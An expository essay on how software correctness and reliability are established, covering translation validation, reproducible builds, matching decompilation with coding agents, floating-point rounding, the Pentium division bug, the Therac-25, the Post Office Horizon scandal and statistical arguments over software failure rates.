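Translation validation checks a compiler's output instead of requiring a proof that the compiler is correct. After each compilation, a separate program called the validator compares the source program with the compiled one. It accepts the result if it can establish that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the source, and otherwise reports an error. No validator can settle every case, so a safe one will reject some correct translations. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler followed by a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. The guarantee covers only the programs that pass, so even a useless compiler that rejected every program would meet it.

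*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome produces software that can shut down a nuclear reactor. Engineers draw a diagram of blocks that add, multiply, compare or switch signals. One program turns the diagram into C, and CompCert turns the C into machine code. Between these steps, a verifier that shares no code with the C generator checks that every block and connection in the diagram appears in the C code and that the C code contains nothing else.

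The verifier can accept different programs for the same diagram. If one block multiplies the output of another that adds, the addition has to come first, but blocks that do not depend on each other can run in either order. Framatome still tests the finished system comprehensively, since even a perfect translation would carry over design errors in the diagram.

Berard and Kreckel have also developed a faster way to copy data, which Framatome has not yet adopted. An algorithm without a correctness proof searches for neighbouring copies to merge, and each change must pass a checker that has been proved correct. In tests on Framatome's hardware, the new compiler made the affected functions 1.64 times as fast on average.

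Some engineers prefer to validate a compiler's output even when a proved compiler such as CompCert is available. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, lead designer of seL4, an operating-system core with its own correctness proof. Heiser argues that validating GCC's output is safer because CompCert's interpretation of C might differ slightly from the one used in the seL4 proof.

Leroy's argument does not require the unproved compiler to be deterministic. A language model could translate C into machine code differently on each attempt, and a proved validator could accept only the correct translations. Proof checkers already screen AI-written mathematics in this way. But a validator cannot check a program against a vague English request, because it needs a precise account of what the request means. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* considers giving prompts precise semantics and using an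 outside tool to enforce them, but says the result would probably be "a very slow, unpredictable, expensive compiler that sometimes fails".

Such tools can do more when a model changes existing code, because the old code can serve as the specification. Claude's rewrite of the recursive function in Vendetect was supposed to return the same results as the original. Although the request to fix a crash was vague, even a modest check that the results matched would have rejected the rewrite. Trail of Bits wants better tools that could prove a model's changes preserve a program's intended behaviour.

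### Reproducible builds

Security is one reason to want a compiler to produce identical machine code every time, as well as correct code. Most users of open-source software install programs that someone else compiled. An attacker who broke into the machine that compiles a web browser could add code that steals passwords without changing the public source code, so inspecting the source would not reveal the attack.

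*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes a defence called reproducible builds. A build is the whole process of turning source code into files that people can install. It is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate those files bit for bit. Volunteers can then compile the browser on their own machines and compare the results with the published version, which will differ if it contains extra code.

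The comparison reveals little if builds that nobody has tampered with also differ. Most often they differ because a tool writes the current date and time into the file. Another cause is a tool recording the name of the build folder. Two builds of a calculator program, made one second apart, could give identical answers to every sum and still fail a bit-for-bit comparison. The imaginary compiler with random registers would cause the same problem, so it would be slightly less useful than *Nondeterminism's not the problem* supposes. Its users could make the comparison work again by publishing the random seed with each build.

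In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, a large volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, "must ship reproducible packages". A package is a program in installable form. Debian's software now blocks new packages from moving into the next release if they fail the reproducibility test, and existing packages if they used to pass but no longer do. In a follow-up message, Gevers accepted that there would be exceptions and invited developers to request them.

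Levsen's service tries to recreate each published Debian package under its original build conditions. In May 2026 it succeeded for 97.2 percent of the next release's packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3 percent of its packages that work on any processor. A separate service run by the Reproducible Builds project varies the conditions to find hidden causes of differences between builds. It reproduced 36,485 packages for PC processors, or 95.4 percent, and found differences in another 1,256. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports a lower share, 66.7 percent, for IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps.

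People used Debian for decades before it imposed this rule, so software can evidently be useful without being reproducible. A matching build shows only that the published file came from the stated source and tools, not that the program is safe. Levsen notes that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. And if volunteers all used the same tampered compiler, they would all get the same tampered program.

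### Matching video games byte for byte

The same kind of comparison can check code written by a language model. Hobbyists who want to study or modify an old video game often have only its machine code, because the publisher never released the source. In matching decompilation, they write new C code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who does this for Nintendo 64 games, as saying that the new code, when compiled with the original compiler and settings, must use the same registers and the same order of instructions.

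Suppose a function in the game doubles a score. A language model is given the machine code and proposes a C function that returns *x* + *x*. The hobbyist compiles it with the original compiler and compares the bytes with those in the game. If they differ, the model can use the differences to revise the function. If they match, the new function will do what the old one did for every possible score, so the hobbyist doesn't need to write any tests.

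An erratic model is acceptable for decompiling games because a wrong answer only means another attempt. Lewis reports in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that agents make basic arithmetic mistakes, for example when calculating where a piece of data sits in memory, but will also try dozens of variations. Lewis often runs two different agents at once because they tend to give different answers, which widens the search.

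The compiler, however, has to be repeatable. If it placed five values in eight registers at random, there would be 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 possible arrangements, so the original source code itself would match the game only about once in 6,720 attempts. Such a compiler would be useless for this job even if it preserved the program's meaning perfectly. A deterministic compiler with bugs works well, because if it mistranslated a line when the game was made, it will mistranslate the same line in the same way now, and the bytes will still match.

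The method has produced substantial results. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, by gambiconf, describes tests of models on 60 functions from two real projects. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, also by gambiconf, reports that an automated process built around a language model matched 74 percent of the functions in a benchmark. The next project was a whole Game Boy Advance game from 2001, *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handled 51 percent of it.

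A match does not prove that the code is the original source. A function that returns *x* + *x* and one that returns 2 × *x* may compile to the same bytes, and the compiled game contains none of the original programmer's comments. The test can also reject code that behaves correctly but uses a different register. For Lewis, a good match should therefore produce the right bytes and also be simple C that a programmer of the time might plausibly have written. The compiler cannot check the second requirement, so a person still has to read the code.

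## Calculators and automatic control systems

A pocket calculator always gives the same answer to the same calculation, and almost nobody checks it. Its determinism may help explain this trust, but it also has other advantages. Arithmetic has an exact specification, since any two numbers have one correct sum and, unless the divisor is zero, one correct quotient. A calculator also performs only a few operations, so its designer can work out a procedure for each and reason about whether it is right for every pair of numbers.

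A calculator's errors are also small, and their size has a known limit. In an introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on a free eight-digit calculator and gets 1.3338204. Multiplying back gives 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too low, because the display cannot hold all the digits of the true quotient. Rounding to eight digits can change this quotient by at most 0.00000005, which becomes about 0.16 when multiplied by 3,145,727. Rounding the product accounts for the rest of the gap.

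### Rounding under IEEE 754

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common double-precision format has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. IEEE 754, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers first published in 1985, defines the results of arithmetic on these numbers.

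For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, the standard requires correct rounding. The processor must return the number it would get by working out the exact answer, with unlimited digits, and then rounding once. The default is to round to the nearest number the format can hold and, at an exact tie, to choose the one whose last binary digit is 0. If ∘ is any of the four arithmetic operations, the computed result is

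(*a* ∘ *b*)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻⁵³

as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format's normal range. The relative error is therefore at most about 0.00000000000000011. Because the rule allows only one answer, processors with quite different circuits have to agree to the last bit.

Correct rounding still produces odd results. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal cannot represent 1/3, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Adding 0.3 to that gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1, gives 0.6. Programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different totals, which is one reason language models can give different outputs for the same input.

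The standard recommends correct rounding for functions such as sines, exponentials and logarithms, but does not require it, because it can take a lot of computation. Suppose a library must give a result to four digits and has calculated 1.2345000, accurate to within 0.0000001. The true value may be just below 1.2345, which rounds to 1.234, or just above it, which rounds to 1.235. The library has to calculate more digits to find out, and the number it needs varies with the input. Many libraries stop early, which allows a slightly larger error. Two of them can then return different last digits for the sine of the same angle, although each returns the same answer every time. Few users notice, because both answers are extremely close to the true value.

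### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, got some wrong results while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. He traced the errors to Intel's new Pentium processor, partly by repeating the work on a computer with an older chip.

*How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article from December of that year, describes how the Pentium divided in base 4, finding one digit of the quotient at a time. The processor looked up a guess for the next digit in a table, multiplied the guess by the divisor, subtracted the product from the remainder and repeated these steps with what was left. It found the table entry from seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor, which gave 2,048 possible entries. Each guess was −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative guesses let a later step subtract part of an earlier one. For example, the processor could build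 3 as one 4 minus 1.

Later steps can correct only small errors, because each digit is worth a quarter of the one before. Together, the later digits can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit in the current place. Five entries contained 0 instead of 2. A guess 2 units too low leaves at least 4/3 of a unit to make up, more than the later digits can add.

Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out the five table entries. Ken Shirriff examined the chip's circuitry for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found that 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. The other 11 did no harm.

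Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, built a model of the fault from the pattern of errors and used it to find much worse cases than Nicely's. One was the division that Schulman did on the free calculator:

| | 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | Multiplied back by 3,145,727 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.33382045 | 4,195,835 |
| Faulty Pentium | 1.33373907 | 4,195,579 |

The Pentium's answer was wrong from the fifth significant digit, and multiplying it by the divisor gave a number that was off by 256. Every faulty Pentium made this mistake every time, so anyone with one could confirm the fault by typing in the two numbers. But nobody could have discovered it by running the division twice, or on two faulty Pentiums, and comparing the answers. Discovering it required a different processor or a check such as multiplying back.

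How much the fault mattered depended on how often people would encounter it. Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon* gives Intel's estimate as once every 27,000 years and IBM's as once every 24 days, which differ by a factor of about 400,000. Intel assumed that a typical spreadsheet user did about 1,000 divisions a day, each with a roughly one in nine billion chance of error. IBM assumed about 4.2 million divisions a day, and thought that the numbers people really put in spreadsheets raised the chance to about one in 100 million. Both companies were describing the same missing entries in the same table, but they made different assumptions about users.

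IBM, which sold computers with its own processors as well as Intel's, stopped selling Pentium machines. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* judged the fault benign for most users, and that judgment was probably right. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

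### Industrial controllers and deadlines

Factories and waterworks run machinery with programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that repeat a three-step cycle. A controller that fills a tank, for example, first reads all its sensors and copies their values into memory. It then runs its program on those stored values. If the water has reached the upper float switch, the program sets the pump to off. Finally, the controller writes all the results to its outputs, and the pump stops.

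The program works from a stored copy of the sensor readings, so if a sensor changes partway through the calculation, every line still uses the same value. The same stored values and internal state always produce the same outputs. This avoids the unpredictable ordering that Lee found troublesome in multithreaded programs.

The cycle also limits the response time. If each cycle takes at most 10 milliseconds and the water reaches the switch just after the controller has read it, almost a full cycle passes before the next reading. The controller then needs up to another 10 milliseconds to calculate and write the result, so the pump gets its command within about 20 milliseconds, plus any delay in the wiring and the switch. A separate timer, the watchdog, typically shuts the outputs off if a cycle runs too long.

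In control, a right answer that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. Suppose a controller heats or cools a chemical bath, each cycle ordering exactly enough to remove the error it has just measured. If the bath is 8 degrees too cold and the correction takes effect at once, the error is gone by the next reading. If every correction arrives one cycle late, the bath is still 8 degrees too cold at the second reading, so the controller orders the same heat again. The first correction brings the bath to the right temperature, and the second then makes it 8 degrees too hot. The bath keeps swinging between 8 degrees too hot and 8 degrees too cold, although every command was right for the reading that produced it.

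Control engineers often call a system deterministic to mean that its response time has a known upper limit, which is different from giving the same output for the same input. The timing can vary within that limit. If a controller must finish each cycle in under 10 milliseconds to keep a tank from overflowing, it can take 8 milliseconds in one cycle and 9 in the next.

Control systems also rely on feedback, which means measuring the result of each action and correcting the remaining error. Suppose a more cautious controller removes half the measured error in each cycle, so an error of 8 degrees falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If an aging heater delivers only 80 percent of the heat ordered, the error falls to 4.8, then 2.9, then 1.7. The bath still reaches the right temperature, but more slowly. Feedback keeps a controller useful even though noisy sensors and aging heaters mean it rarely meets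 exactly the same situation twice.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it is known to have given six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from the radiation. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

The machine had two modes. In electron mode, a weak beam treated the patient directly. In X-ray mode, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which converted the beam into X-rays. If the target was not in place, this beam could kill the patient.

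In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back, changed it to "e" for electron and finished the entry within about eight seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, and one part of the software did not register the change. The target moved out of the way, as electron mode required, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength, and the screen showed only "Malfunction 54".

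The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine and could not reproduce the error, so the hospital put it back into use. In April the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then retraced the keystrokes with the operator until they could produce the message at will. It appeared only when someone made the correction quickly, as an experienced operator would. People testing the machine had typed more slowly.

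This strongly supports the argument for determinism. If the same keystrokes had always produced the same result, the engineers could have found the fault after the first accident in Tyler, and the second patient would not have received the overdose. A log that recorded the time of each keystroke would also have helped.

Unrepeatable timing was only part of what made the Therac-25 deadly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but it had separate electrical circuits that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous position, so the error only blew fuses. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining programming errors on the grounds that the software had been tested extensively and that software does not wear out. Software can fail without wearing out, however, because design mistakes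 are present from the first day.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

English courts made a similar assumption about Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to make up the difference if they held less cash than Horizon recorded. A shortfall could mean that money was missing or that Horizon's figure was wrong, but the Post Office routinely treated it as missing money.

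One fault shows how Horizon could create a shortfall. In 2015 a subpostmaster recorded an £8,000 cash transfer to a small branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen did not respond as expected, the subpostmaster pressed the same key several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. According to Horizon, the branch had received £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after being wrongly convicted of stealing about £74,000. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed convictions from the period with an Act that became law on May 24, 2024.

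Horizon was an ordinary program that was not designed to give varying answers. Some of its faults depended on timing or network failures, so it is a less clear case of repeatable error than the Pentium. The subpostmasters suffered because people assumed that a machine of its kind would produce correct figures.

The law encouraged that inference. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from data entry mistakes. The error in the Pentium's division table fit neither description. After the repeal, courts applied a presumption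 about mechanical instruments, which the Commission took to include computers. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes this presumption, under which courts assume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A defendant can rebut the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defence shows the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it has to prove it worked. Finding this evidence is difficult. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall on the screen, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Chakrabarti telling the House of Lords that the presumption in effect reverses the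 criminal burden of proof in some cases.

The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew about the faults. But a rule requiring the Post Office to show that Horizon worked would have made it much harder to keep evidence of those faults out of court.

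### The presumption in English law today

The presumption has survived the scandal so far. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible reforms. It proposed that any change cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyser readings. A breathalyser has one narrow task and anyone can test it on a gas with a known amount of alcohol, which seems a reasonable ground for excluding it. Excluding it as a device that only records makes less sense, because it too uses software to produce its number.

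In its response, BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit for purpose, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment. In March she tried a milder version that would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservative opposition, agreed that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", according to Parallel Parliament. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

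The main argument against abolition is that courts handle an enormous amount of computer evidence, including in routine driving cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) note the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, responded to this argument in the March debate. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal justice still functions in both countries.

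At the same May meeting, the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so they would not abolish the presumption. They would belong in Part 20, which deals with hearsay. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change Part 20. Most of those amendments took effect on October 5, 2026, with the presumption still in place.

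### How much determinism explains

A calculator could be accurate without being deterministic. If it rounded every answer that doesn't fit the display up or down at random, 2 ÷ 3 would sometimes give 0.6666666 and sometimes 0.6666667, but the error would always be less than one unit in the last digit. A carpenter dividing a plank into three would not notice the randomness, and should much prefer this calculator to a Pentium that repeats an error in the fifth digit.

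An accountant would have more reason to complain, because accountants often check a total by working it out twice, and with this calculator they would have to decide how large a difference to ignore. Determinism makes such comparisons simple, and it might have saved a life after the first accident in Tyler. But people can rely on the calculator's answer because the right answer is exactly defined, the error is limited and anyone can check it by multiplying back, not because of determinism. Controllers get a comparable safeguard from feedback and from independent circuits like the ones in the Therac-20. The subpostmasters had a cash count that disagreed with Horizon, but the Post Office used it as evidence against them instead of as a check on the software.

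## How deterministic programs come to have failure probabilities

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the program that processes flight plans for British air traffic control and its backup, so staff had to process plans by hand. According to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*, the outage led to more than 1,500 cancelled flights. NATS, which runs the service, says no such case had occurred among the more than 15 million plans the program had handled over five years.

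If an airline had filed that flight plan in the program's first week, the program would presumably have stopped then. Yet it seems natural to say that it failed about once in 15 million uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that software does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect by its specification, so to that extent its reliability is "meaningless". But the program's inputs come from the outside world in an order nobody can predict. Since its response to each input is fixed, the probability of failure is the probability that a bad input arrives.

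Let Q(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*. These probabilities together make up the usage profile. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the program gives a wrong output when it receives *x*. Then

failure probability = Σ Q(*x*) *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every possible input. For a deterministic program, *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1, so the formula simply adds up the probabilities of the inputs on which the program fails. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the failure probability of deterministic programs in this way. For a probabilistic component, *f*(*x*) can be anything from 0 to 1. A deterministic program is 99.9 percent reliable on a single use if its failing inputs make up 0.1 percent of what users send it.

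The same program can therefore have different failure probabilities in different places, as Intel and IBM found when they estimated how often the Pentium's missing table entries would cause errors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied tests of reactor protection software that base the usage profile on the accidents the software may face. A leaking coolant pipe and a ruptured steam-generator tube produce different temperatures, pressures and water levels, so faulty software might handle one accident and fail in the other.

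### Two programs that fail on 1 percent of uses

Suppose an airline flies 1,000 routes, all equally popular, and wants a program that quotes the baggage fee for each. Program A is always wrong on ten routes and always right on the rest. Program B has a 1 percent chance of being wrong on each request, whatever the route. Both have a failure probability of 0.01 (10 × 0.001 × 1 for A and 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 for B), but the airline would have to manage them very differently.

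One test of A on the route from London to Rome shows whether A quotes that route correctly, and the result holds until somebody changes the program. A tester who tries all 1,000 routes once will find all ten faults, and a programmer can correct them. The same 1,000 tests of B will also produce about ten wrong quotes, but on different routes each time, and a programmer who examined those routes would find no fault specific to them.

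Repeating a request to A is useless, because a customer who gets a wrong quote will get the same one again. With B, two independent attempts both fail only once in 10,000 requests. Retrying helps only if the airline can tell that the first quote was wrong. Otherwise it has two different quotes and no way to choose, although it could request a third and take a vote.

The programs also spread their mistakes differently. Under A, someone who flies a bad route every week gets a wrong quote every week, while most customers never get a wrong quote. Under B, every weekly flyer gets a wrong quote about once every two years. Which is better depends on the harm. Small overcharges spread over everyone may be tolerable, but an error that always falls on the same people can ruin them.

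A's failures can also happen all at once. If a festival puts a fifth of the airline's customers on the ten bad routes, A's failure probability jumps from 1 percent to 20 percent. B's stays at 1 percent under any usage profile, because its *f*(*x*) is the same for every route.

An attacker changes the usage profile on purpose. A customer who discovers that A undercharges on one route can book it repeatedly and tell others, and A will fail on all of their requests. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a more serious case, in which a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode. Ordinary users may never enter that combination, but a malicious insider who knows it could keep the software out of service almost continually. No input makes B fail every time, but an attacker can still repeat the same request and wait for a lucky mistake. The chance of at least one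 in 100 attempts is 63 percent, so the airline would want to limit how often anyone can ask.

Few real components behave exactly like B. A language model may be almost always right on some requests, almost always wrong on others and erratic on the rest, so it can have some of the problems of both A and B.

### How much testing supports a claim

Suppose the airline wants evidence that a program fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. It draws test requests at random from the usage profile, and the program gets them all right. If its failure probability is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The airline can choose *n* so that a program with a failure probability of *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

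(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, this gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the airline needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the required number of runs is about 3/*p*.

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs without failure, 95% confidence | Runs without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
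| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95 percent describes the test, which a program that fails at least once in 1,000 uses would pass at most one time in 20. The chance that a particular program is good enough, given that it passed, also depends on what the airline had reason to believe beforehand. If the program fails once during the test, the airline can still make the claim after about 4,740 total runs with no second failure. But if a programmer repairs the fault, the airline has a new program and should start counting again.

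The calculation does not require *f*(*x*) to be 0 or 1, so it applies to both programs A and B. Ladkin and Littlewood do require the program to be deterministic and to have no memory of earlier uses that could affect the result, so that each outcome is independent of the ones before. A component that makes a fresh random choice on every use can also produce independent outcomes, as in coin tosses, the textbook example of this mathematics.

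The other conditions are harder to meet than they look. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the usage profile in service must be identical to the one in the test, because even one additional input could switch on the maintenance mode. Engineers can also overlook an input. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that the software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

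Testers must also notice every failure. If the people who grade a language model's answers miss half of its mistakes, 2,995 apparently correct answers support only a claim of fewer than one failure in 500. Graders can easily check a baggage fee against a price list, but they will have more trouble checking a summary of a long contract.

When a deterministic program has few possible inputs, testing each one once shows whether it ever fails. The airline could try A once on each of its 1,000 routes and know for certain, whereas 2,995 random tests would leave some doubt. Testing every input soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

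### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules allow some kinds of failure no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule above, a test would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure to show, at 95 percent confidence, that a system meets this limit. That is roughly 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

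Testing faster than real time helps for rarely used systems. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years under Butler and Finelli's formula. But a flight-control computer already processes ten or more inputs a second and can run only a little faster, so testing it takes about as long as the flight time being simulated.

Another idea is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Each repair made failures rarer, so the remaining bugs took longer to find.

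Littlewood and Strigini independently reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that people had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its builders can feasibly collect. Cheaper computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that judged the answers was correct.

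None of these difficulties comes from randomness in the software. A deterministic flight-control program needs its three billion hours as much as any other. But engineers can often gather another kind of evidence about a deterministic program by examining its code and trying to show that it contains no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to check a theory that turns confidence that a program is fault-free into a cautious prediction of failure-free operation.

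If engineers are justifiably 99 percent confident that a program has no faults, there is at least a 99 percent chance that it will never fail. A program known only to fail less than once in 1,000 uses might well fail within a week. This reasoning doesn't apply to Program B, which has some chance of failing on every request. Its chance of handling 1,000 requests without a mistake is only 0.004 percent.

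The 99 percent is hard to justify. Doing so would require data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that nobody was collecting such data. Still, software that people can analyse has a real advantage here, which matters most where testing cannot show that the requirements are met.

### The objection that software failures are systematic

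Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to give software a failure rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for Trail of Bits, applies their objection to AI. Hardware parts fail at random when they wear out or radiation damages them, and engineers have measured how often this happens. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault causes them and they recur whenever the same conditions do, until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if its failures were random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design faults behind them.

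Khlaaf thinks machine learning makes matters worse. Developers of ordinary safety-critical software use stricter methods as the stakes rise, including mathematical proof and exhaustive analysis of the code. Many of these methods do not work on a trained model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also thinks the model's failures are too novel and varied to quantify the way engineers quantify those of control systems.

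Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, criticize the mathematics using the example of a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. The program works 65,535 times in a row, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Just before that run, the rule of 3/*p* would have given a failure probability below about one in 22,000, with 95 percent confidence.

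Another of Daniels and Tudor's programs cannot handle February 29. If it started running on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of February 28, 2020, and failed the next day. They also observe that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them will work for two hours, though statistically this counts the same as running one copy for a million hours.

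Tudor had put the point more simply in an email to a safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), writing that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". Daniels and Tudor note that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also warns that developing software to one of its levels does not give the software a failure rate. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, does allow statistical evidence.

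Littlewood and Strigini replied in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) that a program whose behaviour depends on the date has the date as one of its inputs, so a test that leaves out leap days has not sampled the usage profile. They call this a textbook mistake and see no reason in it to give up statistics. Ladkin similarly argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that because the counter's value carries over from one run to the next, the runs are not independent and the formula never applied to them. Engineers can make the formula apply by resetting the memory before every run, as they do with many systems that shut down reactors in an emergency.

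If a program cannot be reset so often, assessors can legitimately count everything from one restart to the next as a single use, but this can leave them with very little evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a customer who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product because it has run for 100 million hours without failure. Each run, from switching on to switching off, is one enormous input that has probably never occurred before and probably never will again. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the customer's claim because they cannot see how the customer could show that future use will resemble past use closely enough.

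The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Ladkin accepts that an engineer cannot just look up a number in IEC 61508's table and apply it to a program, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. They disagree about less demanding targets. The software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000 because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this target. Treating demands as independent was reasonable there because a reactor may go a year between them.

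Daniels and Tudor would rely on good development practice instead, and they cite nearly 30 years of successful flying with software built to the aviation standard. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this appeal to experience is itself a vague statistical argument. They say it would need figures on how many systems met the target and some reason to credit the standard for that.

The statisticians have the stronger argument. A failure with a systematic cause can still occur at random times, as when program A gives a wrong quote on one of its ten bad routes. Khlaaf is right that a programmer cannot find the fault from a failure rate. But a regulator deciding whether to permit a system needs to know how often it will fail, and a list of possible causes does not provide that.

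Khlaaf's objection is stronger for the usage profile. Nobody can say what share of requests to a general-purpose chatbot will be about medicine, tax or poetry, or how those shares will change. Khlaaf recommends that developers define the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate, and assess its risks for each use separately. A statistician would ask for much the same thing, because the formula can't be applied without Q(*x*).

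### Failure rates for language models

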